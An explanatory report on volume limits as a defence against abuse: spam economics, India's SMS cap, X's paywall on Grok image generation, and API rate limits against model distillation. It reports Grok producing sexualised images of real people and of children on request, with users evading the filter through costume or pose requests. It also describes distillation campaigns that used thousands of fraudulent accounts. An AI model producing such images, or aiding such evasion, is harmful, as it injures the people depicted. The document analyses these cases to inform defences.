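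A per-account quota works by making each account nearly worthless to the spammer. At 500 emails a day, the Storm botnet would have earned a fifth of a cent per account daily. A ten-cent account would have had to survive 51 days to pay for itself. Storm would also have needed about 1.8 million accounts to keep up its volume. The quota's effectiveness therefore depends largely on the price of fake accounts.

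Storm avoided sending quotas because its hijacked computers delivered mail directly to the recipients' providers. Most of the blocking happened on the receiving side. Of the 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist, and when the researchers had Storm send mail to test accounts at Gmail, only about seven pharmacy emails in 100,000 reached the inbox.

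These figures come from one campaign in 2008 and are based on only 28 sales, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.12 per million by chance alone. The researchers warn against applying the rate to other spam. The general point would hold even if the estimate were far too low, since ten times as many sales would still earn an account only two cents a day.

Quotas work well against crude advertising sent to everybody but are much weaker against a smaller number of more effective messages. A fraudster who takes $500 from one recipient in 10,000 earns five cents per message, so 500 messages a day bring in $25. Generative AI can raise the earnings per message by writing to each person individually, with details that make the message believable.

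### Three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the weakest point in the spam business, from the email to the payment. They combined three months of spam data with more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites and noted who processed the payments. A few banks processed payments for 95% of the medicines, imitation luxury goods and software advertised in spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) puts the number of banks at three and adds that spammers rarely changed banks because of the cost.

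A spammer can replace a lost email account much more easily than a bank willing to take card payments for counterfeit watches, so banks are a better target than email accounts. According to Discover, the researchers proposed that Visa and Mastercard automatically refuse to settle payments to the accounts of known spammers. Most buyers had American cards, and similar restrictions already existed for some online gambling.

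If 95% of orders had failed at the payment stage, Storm's commission would have dropped to $175 a day, and it would still have needed to send as many emails. Its operators would have given up or looked for another bank.

Savage also describes the finances of a programme that spammers work for. Direct costs such as goods and commissions took 70.8% of its revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, leaving a profit of 16.3%. If direct costs fell in proportion to sales and indirect costs stayed fixed, losing 56% of sales would have eliminated the profit. About a tenth of the spammers brought in 80% of the revenue, so a volume limit that affected only that tenth would have had to cut their sales by 70% to have the same effect. Refusing the programme's card payments would affect all of its spammers at once.

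Payment controls have a narrower reach than volume limits, however, because they only work when a customer pays a merchant by card. They can't stop a swindler who asks for gift cards, or a rumour on WhatsApp, which involves no payment. They also require someone to identify the guilty merchants, which took these researchers a long series of test purchases, and Discover notes that the proposal raises civil liberties questions. But where the harm consists of selling something, blocking payments is probably a better use of effort than limiting messages.

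### India's daily limit on text messages

Companies imposed all of these limits on their own customers or on people who wanted to reach those customers. A government regulator, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), applied a limit to every phone company in the country. From 27 September 2011, none could let a customer send more than 100 text messages a day from one SIM card. The rule was meant to stop unsolicited advertising by telemarketers who used ordinary phone numbers to avoid registering.

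TRAI had asked for opinions on such a cap a year earlier. Only four of the about 53 people and organisations that replied supported it. Opponents pointed out that telemarketers could buy more SIM cards, and two state-owned phone companies also thought the cap would not help.

TRAI doubled the daily SMS limit to 200 on 1 November 2011. *TRAI extends per day SMS limit to 200* (Voice&Data) describes abundant complaints from phone companies and consumers before the change. In January 2012 TRAI exempted messages sent to machines by people or other machines. *Free speech in telecommunications* (Kothari, 2012) recounts that organisations of disabled people also objected to the limit, because deaf people relied on text messages.

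A campaign group called Telecom Watchdog challenged the limit in the Delhi High Court, which ruled on 13 July 2012 (Sikri, 2012, *Telecom Watchdog vs Union Of India & Another*). TRAI's lawyer argued that the airwaves are public property and that people have a right not to receive messages as well as a right to send them. The court accepted much of this argument for advertising. It held that purely commercial messages have little or no protection as free speech under Indian law and intrude on people's privacy, and that 200 a day was a reasonable maximum for them.

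The court struck down the limit for everyone else. TRAI had set the limit only to stop commercial spam, so it had no justification for restricting people who wanted to spread ideas or information. The judges left TRAI free to write a separate rule for unwanted non-commercial messages, provided the rule was reasonable and aimed at protecting recipients.

The judgment doesn't address a practical difficulty this created. A phone company can count messages without reading them, but the count doesn't show which ones are advertisements. Once the limit applied only to advertising, companies needed another way to identify it, and the volume cap lost its main advantage of being enforceable by counting alone.

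Four days later a telecoms tribunal struck down the limit in a separate case brought by Aditya Thackeray. He complained that TRAI had never explained how it arrived at 100 or 200, according to TelecomTalk's *Supreme Court Restores 200 SMS Cap Limit*, and the tribunal called the ceiling arbitrary. In December 2012 the Supreme Court suspended the tribunal's decision while it considered TRAI's appeal, which put the limit of 200 back in force (Business Standard, 2012).

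By then, under an order of November 2012, TRAI let phone companies offer discounts on only the first 100 messages a day from each SIM card and required them to charge at least 50 paisa (half a rupee) for each one after that. A person who sent 1,000 messages in a day from one SIM card would pay at least 450 rupees for the last 900, but someone who split them evenly across ten SIM cards could send them all at the discounted rate.

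The results were poor. TRAI's *The Telecommunication Tariff (Sixty Fifth Amendment) Order, 2020* (2020) acknowledges that complaints about unsolicited calls and messages were still rising in 2017. The order also describes the cost to lawful senders. People connected with Indian Railways protested that the minimum price was a drain on its funds, because it had to send large numbers of texts to run and maintain its trains safely. Complaints might have risen even more without the minimum price, but TRAI no longer thought the benefit worth the harm and withdrew the rule.

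The regulator also observed that phone companies don't examine the content of personal messages, so they can't tell in advance which ones are advertising, and that restricting everyone preventively might do more harm than good. It relied instead on rules from 2018 that required businesses to register before sending advertisements and let phone companies act on complaints. Customers had to prove their identity and address to get a SIM card, so a company could trace an offender who changed numbers.

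This system kept volume caps as a penalty. According to TRAI (2024), a phone company could restrict an unregistered telemarketer to 20 calls and 20 messages a day, and disconnect the number after repeated violations. That limit is a tenth of the one the court had considered, but it applied only to numbers with a complaint against them. Some companies objected that it came too late, after the spam had gone out. TRAI agreed, but accepted the delay to avoid restricting everyone else.

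Volume also helps define what the rules cover. TRAI (2026) defines "bulk" as more than 20 messages or calls on the same or similar subject in 24 hours, more than 100 in seven days or more than 300 in 30 days. Someone who sends 20 a day stays within the first limit but passes the second on the sixth day. Staying within all three limits at a steady rate means sending no more than ten a day. The words "same or similar" keep a busy person's ordinary conversations out of the count. They also mean that someone has to compare the messages' subjects, which becomes harder when software can word every copy differently.

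## Limits on how many images and videos an account can generate

Generating images takes a lot of computing power, and generating video takes more because a clip consists of many frames. Companies commonly limit how much of both each account can generate, with a small allowance for free users and a larger one for subscribers. Limits that rise with payment can protect processors from overload, but they offer little protection against harm, since anyone who wants to make harmful images can pay for a higher limit.

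One company, Elon Musk's xAI, did use payment as a safety measure. Users of X, the social network xAI owns, can mention its chatbot Grok in a post and get a public reply. The image features on X were at first free "with daily limits", according to Thomson's *Musk’s Grok limits image generation to paid users on X*. In January 2026, after users had mass-produced sexualised images of real people, X cut the allowance for non-paying users to zero.

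### How the images spread

xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website in August 2025. On X, users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and requests escalated throughout December, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group. On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls.

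Image requests to Grok surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

These images were also unusually easy to make and publish. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how an abuser previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply did all of this, so any limit on generating images also limited publishing them.

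### How many were sexualised

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, classified 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, a figure repeated in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026) had already examined 20,000 images for AI Forensics, mostly from before the surge. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh measured an hourly rate, which Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

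| Who counted | Period of the images | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53%, not scaled up |
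| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The results are fairly consistent. The Times estimate is about 8,300 images an hour over nine days, close to Oh's count, while CCDH used a broader definition. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours, although a still picture takes less effort to make than a video.

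None of these figures is a count of unlawful images. CCDH counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, and its report did not say how many images were made without the subject's consent, as an AFP story on SpaceDaily points out. CCDH extrapolated its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in the sample. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, so Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates the estimate by writing "at least" 23,000.

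### What the paywall did to the numbers

X introduced the paywall overnight on 8–9 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had contacted the company on 5 January and given it until the 9th to explain itself, according to RTTNews. The timing suggests that pressure from regulators played a part, though X did not say so.

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images dropped significantly, but they don't say by how much. The drop can be estimated from AI Forensics' data, in which verified users, mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had kept generating images at the same rate and nobody had subscribed to use the tool, the total would have fallen by 78%.

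Grok's account would still have posted about 108,000 images a day, 22% of the roughly 490,000 it had been posting. That is three times the daily average before Musk's post.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in AI Forensics' first sample to below 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall reduces the number of images but shouldn't change the mix much, unless subscribers ask for different things, so AI Forensics infers that X had also added some safeguards. X may have added them at the same time as the paywall, since NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* found on 9 January that Grok's reply account had largely stopped producing sexualised images of identifiable people.

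X said on 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and that the block also applied to paid subscribers (TechSpot, 2026).

Because the two measures overlapped, nobody can determine the exact effect of each, but AI Forensics' percentages allow a rough comparison. It starts with a hypothetical 1,000 images from late December and assumes that subscribers' requests resembled everyone else's and that the content block refused only images of people in minimal attire.

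| Measure | Images of people in minimal attire | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 530 | 470 |
| Paywall only | 117 | 103 |
| Content block only | At most 52 | 470 |
| Both | At most 11 | 103 |

On these assumptions, the content block removes more of the sexualised images than the paywall does and removes no others. The paywall also removes 367 other images. Real filters are less precise than this, and some of the other images were also harmful, including Nazi and Islamic State propaganda that Bouchaud found.

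### Paying users can be traced

*Grok'd*, an analysis by the non-profit research group CIR, makes the best case for X's paywall. Subscribers have given billing details, so X can identify them and, where appropriate, pass their data to the authorities. They also find it harder to open several accounts or return after a ban. CIR concedes that X accepts cryptocurrency, which can hide a payer's identity, but expects the extra trouble of paying that way to deter casual users.

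Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, accepts that the change may "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability", but calls it the monetisation of abuse. It says traceability is little comfort when so few people are convicted of intimate image abuse.

Later evidence supports Refuge's doubts. Fontana and colleagues studied Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March, when X had restricted image requests to subscribers and the content block was in place. They visited Grok's reply page at random times with ten accounts and collected about two million conversations, of which 50,041 contained an analysable Grok image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

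The 1,526 requests came from 839 users, who made them in public. If the paywall was working, all of them were subscribers whom X could identify. The prospect of being traced evidently did not deter them, though it might have if X had regularly suspended people or reported them to the police.

The 3% can't be compared directly with the 53% of December. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok produced it, a much narrower test than minimal attire. The abuse was still going on weeks after both measures took effect. The daily share fluctuated, mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%. The researchers have no sample from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether the measures reduced the abuse.

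### Would a lower limit have helped?

X could have kept the free service and lowered everyone's daily limit instead. How well that works depends on how many images each abuser makes.

Abuse in the Delft study was fairly concentrated. The 170 users who appeared more than once made 56.2% of the abusive requests, and the nine most active made 20.3%, or about 34 each in 37 days. A strict limit would have restrained these people. But 669 others appeared only once. Suspending every user after the first abusive request in the sample would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. (Since this is a sample, the users' true totals were higher.)

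A limit would also restrict people who were doing nothing wrong. By March, Grok was making about 32 other images for every abusive one that the study confirmed, so an across-the-board cap would have blocked about 32 harmless images for every abusive one. In the first week of January, the ratio was closer to one to one. Such a cap would therefore have been much easier to justify during the January surge than in March.

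CIR suggests using volume as a signal of abuse. Its analysts collected 1,625 image-editing requests from one hour on 7 January and found that a few prolific accounts produced much of the abuse. CIR recommends that platforms watch high-volume users and temporarily restrict new accounts that make many sexualised requests. Six of the twenty most prolific accounts had joined in 2025, so most were not created for this purpose. The approach requires a person or software to read the requests, which CIR thinks would have been easy because more than half used similar or repeated wording.

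### Other ways to reach the same model

The paywall covered only requests to Grok's account on X. Gold reports in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that it didn't cover an "edit image" button on the same site, and NBC News found that the standalone app and the Grok tab within X still let users digitally undress people without paying. CIR's analysts didn't need to log in to use Grok's website, and a service can't enforce a quota for each person without identifying its users.

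AI Forensics reports that the website also produced images and videos of full nudity and sexual acts, which were far more explicit than anything the Grok account posted on X. People could still use the website to make sexualised images on 20 January. Those images were private until someone shared them, so the restrictions on X probably reduced public humiliation, even if some users moved to the website.

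The content block also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis after mid-January but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the Delft sample, people often got what they wanted by asking for a costume, a more transparent fabric or a different pose. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a filter has to check the photograph, the request and the result together, because a harmless-sounding edit can sexualise a real person.

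### Regulators asked about safeguards

By 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. French authorities were already investigating, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. The European Commission also opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

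The biggest cases are still undecided. Ofcom narrowed the British inquiry to illegal content in October and has made no finding so far (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February it had decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so its case covers Grok on X but not Grok's own site, which the paywall also left out. The Commission had not decided its case by early December either. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok.

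Canada's privacy commissioner was the first to finish investigating, in June. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-004* (2026) considered whether X and xAI had valid consent to produce sexualised deepfakes of individuals. The commissioner found that the companies had broken the law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards (Bryant, *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*). BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI accepted only some of the recommendations. According to The American Bazaar (2026), the commissioner credited the company with later improvements, including restrictions on editing images of real people, but can't impose fines or compel changes.

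Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers must have adequate technical safeguards to prevent such material. The ban has no daily image threshold and applies to both paying and non-paying users.

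### Why one image is enough

A limit on each account can ease the congestion that causes most of the damage from a flood of generated books or stock photographs. But even a single sexualised picture of a real person harms its subject, so a quota of one such picture a day would still let every account on X harm someone every day.

A quota for each account also doesn't limit how many images or videos are made of one victim, because fifty strangers can each make one request and all stay within their limits. Bouchaud describes a post whose comments contained a series of degrading and sexual requests about the same picture, all of which Grok fulfilled.

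A rule about who may edit a photograph would fit the harm better than a cap. In Bouchaud's data, 95.3% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. These figures include ordinary questions as well as image requests, but they suggest that X could have stopped a great deal of abuse by letting only the person who posted a photograph ask Grok to edit it. X could enforce this rule, like a cap, without judging content. Determined abusers could still save the photograph and repost it, so X would also need a filter.

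The number of images affects how much work it takes to clean them up. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. At Oh's rate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, three people would each have had more than 2,200 to review every hour, and a 78% reduction would still have left each with about 490. Limits on new images also don't remove existing ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

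LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) records that X called the paywall an "extra layer of protection". Speed is a real argument for the paywall, because a company can restrict access overnight, while a filter takes longer to get right and users immediately start looking for ways around it. On the day the paywall appeared, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material. But X could have switched off image editing for everyone just as quickly and restored it once the safeguards worked. Unlike a complete pause, the paywall let subscribers keep making lawful pictures, though some of them also kept making unlawful ones.

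## API rate limits and the copying of AI models through queries

A company can use an AI model's answers to help train a rival, but the damage depends on how many answers one party collects, because a single answer is of little use. A volume limit should therefore suit this problem better than it suits sexualised images.

The copying method is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) a large set of questions and saves its answers, then trains a weaker model (the student) to make those answers more probable. Training adjusts the student to reduce

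−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ the teacher's answer, *p* the probability that the student gives to that answer and *N* the number of questions. Each pair shows the student how the teacher handled one problem. To handle problems that nobody asked the teacher about, the student needs examples from many kinds of task, so *N* is usually large. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts, and each of those uses up another request.

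AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to competitors covertly distilling Anthropic's models in breach of its terms.

### What one customer may request

Anthropic sorts most API customers into three tiers and moves them up as they use the service more. OpenAI similarly raises a customer's limits as the customer buys more.

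| Anthropic tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests a minute | Output tokens a minute, Opus 5.5 | Output tokens a minute, Fable 5 | Batch requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 500,000 |

The limit on requests per minute applies to each of the two models separately. For bulk work, a customer can submit a batch of up to 100,000 requests, which wait in a queue until the model processes them.

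The per-minute limits leave plenty of room for copying, but the monthly spending caps are tighter. At 400,000 output tokens a minute, an organisation on the lowest tier could collect a billion tokens from Opus 5.5 in about 42 hours without a spending cap. If each exchange (a request and its answer) costs five cents, that tier's $500 cap allows 10,000 exchanges a month, and the Scale tier's $200,000 cap allows only four million.

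Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't. It has never offered its Mythos 5 model to the general public and has seen no attempts to distil it, but it has seen attempts to distil publicly available models.

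### Millions of exchanges through thousands of accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

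Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account, which ordinary use can easily match. A coding agent sends a request at almost every step of its work, so a programmer whose agent makes 150 requests a day passes 667 on the fifth day.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around this average. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. Some accounts belonged to resellers, who mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, so those accounts' total traffic was higher than these counts.

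Anthropic reported larger campaigns later in the year. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, it told two US senators on 10 June that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges. In September it raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges between May and July. It also described campaigns by several other companies, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai).

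| Campaign, by Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April – 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests passed to Claude | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March – April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu, one operation in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |

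Most of these rates are unremarkable for a single customer. Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent no more requests all day than Anthropic now lets an organisation on its lowest tier send in one minute to the Opus 4 models that Alibaba was using.

The two totals for Alibaba overlap in time. If only 28.8 million exchanges took place by 5 June, at least 122 million took place in the next eight weeks, which means the campaign sped up from 640,000 exchanges a day to about 2.2 million. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found accounts it had missed in June.

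Two other American companies, OpenAI and Google, have made similar complaints. OpenAI has done so since early 2025, and Google published its own account of the problem in 2026. Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that both joined Anthropic in February in accusing Chinese companies of coordinated copying. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory that six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Anthropic had also accused all of the six except StepFun.

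### How long a campaign takes

If each account may make *k* requests a day and a company has *A* accounts, collecting *N* outputs takes

*T* = *N* / (*kA*)

days. For the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, the formula gives these times:

| Daily limit per account | One account | 100 accounts | 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 years | 160 days | 16 hours |
| 100 | 438 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 days |
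| 10 | 4,400 years | 44 years | 67 days |

A limit of 100 requests a day would make copying a model hopeless for someone with one account, but would delay a company with 24,000 accounts by only a week. To make the company's copying take a year, Anthropic would have to limit every account to fewer than two requests a day.

The total number of queries a company can make is the limit per account, *k*, times its number of accounts, *A*. It can therefore offset a halved limit by doubling its accounts, so the protection depends on the price of accounts, as it does with spam.

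Bans help by shortening the life of each account. If each account can produce *k* outputs a day and survives *L* days, a campaign to collect *N* outputs needs at least *N*/(*kL*) accounts. With a limit of 100 a day and bans after a week, 16 million outputs would require about 22,900 accounts, close to the number that Anthropic found. Catching accounts after one day would raise this to 160,000. Faster detection and lower limits have the same effect on the number of accounts needed, but faster detection burdens honest customers much less.

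### How many outputs a useful copy needs

The campaigns' totals don't show how much data copying requires, because the companies may have taken more than they needed. Experiments suggest that some abilities can be copied with little data. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected answers and reasoning from Google's Gemini for 59,000 questions, then picked the best 1,000 to train an open-weight model. The trained model beat o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, on competition mathematics. DeepSeek used far more data in January 2025, when it trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples made with its own R1 model.

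Under a limit of 100 requests a day per account, 100 accounts could collect 59,000 answers in six days, and 1,000 accounts could collect 800,000 in eight. A limit strict enough to stop either collection effort would make the API unusable for most paying customers.

Both experiments started with student models that already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, so the examples mainly had to teach them to reason at length. Matching a leading model across software engineering, tool use and other long tasks probably takes more examples. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer. It counts Alibaba's exchanges at 151 million, so the number that produced those gains could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

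The largest exchange totals probably overstate the amount of new training data. If an agent takes 50 steps to repair a program, the log may contain 50 exchanges, but a developer might use them as one training example. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure, and that most of Zhipu's exchanges went to cleaning up text it had already collected.

### Counting accounts together

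A per-account limit fails because each of the 24,000 accounts gets its own allowance. If the AI company can tell that one organisation controls them all, it can count their requests together. A limit of 1,000 requests a day for the whole group would lengthen the campaign from 16 hours to 44 years.

Anthropic looks for this kind of link between accounts, and says DeepSeek's had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In an example it gives, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Because banned accounts are quickly replaced, Anthropic tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group. After it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba,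 the traffic soon moved to another pool.

Volume can still help identify suspects. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for usage out of proportion to a subscription, and for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend comparing activity across AI developers and cloud providers. If a campaign splits its requests evenly among three companies, each company sees only a third of them.

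Counting requests from several accounts together doesn't help when the requests come from real users. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and saved the answers for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors that had obtained them from services that people used to access Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying such conversations harder to stop than direct copying. A buyer of transcripts doesn't need to send Claude any requests, so limits on the buyer's accounts can't apply.

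AI companies can also make each output less useful to a copier, which raises *N* in the formula. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which leaves less material for training a student model. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

### The cost to other customers

Lower limits would hurt honest customers most, because they have no reason to spread their work over many accounts. A small company whose 2,000 users each ask ten questions a day needs 20,000 requests a day through one account. Under a limit of 100 requests per account per day, it would have to close, while a copier with 24,000 accounts would finish its queries within a week.

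Researchers also need large numbers of outputs. Suppose a university group tests whether a model answers consistently by asking it 5,000 questions ten times each. Those 50,000 requests would take 500 days at 100 a day, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. Under the present limits, the group could submit all 50,000 requests in one batch if it had the money.

Other defences burden legitimate users too. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because copiers most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. People who use these routes legitimately now face more checks. A newer safeguard prevents new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that precede Claude's reasoning, which also limits developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons.

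Altered answers could do more harm than a refusal. A researcher who reaches a rate limit gets an error message and knows to wait. But if the company mistakes a researcher for someone copying the model and deliberately worsens its answers, the researcher might publish results based on them with no way of knowing they were altered.

### What the accused companies and their defenders reply

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). He did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot had not answered a request for comment when Johnson reported the accusation.

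The next day Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the timing by joking that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Shen (2026) quotes the joke in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* and reports that other AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless".

Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. The US government restricted Fable on 12 June and lifted the restriction at the end of the month. Access returned on 1 July, but some customers had been able to use the model earlier. Moonshot also did not need to train all of K3 on Fable's answers. A developer can build most of a model by other means and use distillation in the final stages, which take much less time.

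But the evidence against K3 is thin. The three agencies assert that Moonshot took "significant" Fable data for K3 but don't say how much. Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic says that when Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, the vast majority went to Opus models.

The agencies' advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. For Moonshot, the advisory lists GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't disprove the campaigns, but they are a reason to want the underlying evidence.

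Anthropic's accounts are much more detailed. It says it traced campaigns through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else can, but it has a commercial interest in restraining these competitors, and outsiders can't check its attributions without the logs.

The Chinese government rejected the claims about Moonshot and insisted that the country's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Anthropic's counts, even if they are all right, measure only how many answers Chinese companies collected. Nobody has shown publicly how much worse the companies' models would be without those answers, so the counts don't establish whether the progress was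 independent.

Critics also dispute the word "theft". The experts quoted by Shen point out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, so copying it may breach a contract without infringing intellectual property. Johnson notes that American AI companies trained their own models largely on other people's work, mostly without consent or payment. That makes their complaint awkward, although using false identities and stolen payment cards would be wrong regardless of who owned the output.

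### Government responses

In April 2026 the White House promised to share information with AI companies, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had committed only to exploring measures. The same month, the chairmen of two House committees announced an investigation into Chinese AI models.

Trade concerns have stalled tougher measures. In June Reuters reported that the US planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Uren says the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration still had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. By then China had threatened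 countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

Congress has several proposals before it. A bipartisan bill from October would have federal officials write guidance for companies on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging lawmakers to pass an earlier bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). The House investigation ended that month with a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee. The report found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. It recommends imposing costs on illicit extraction and sharing more information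 about threats.

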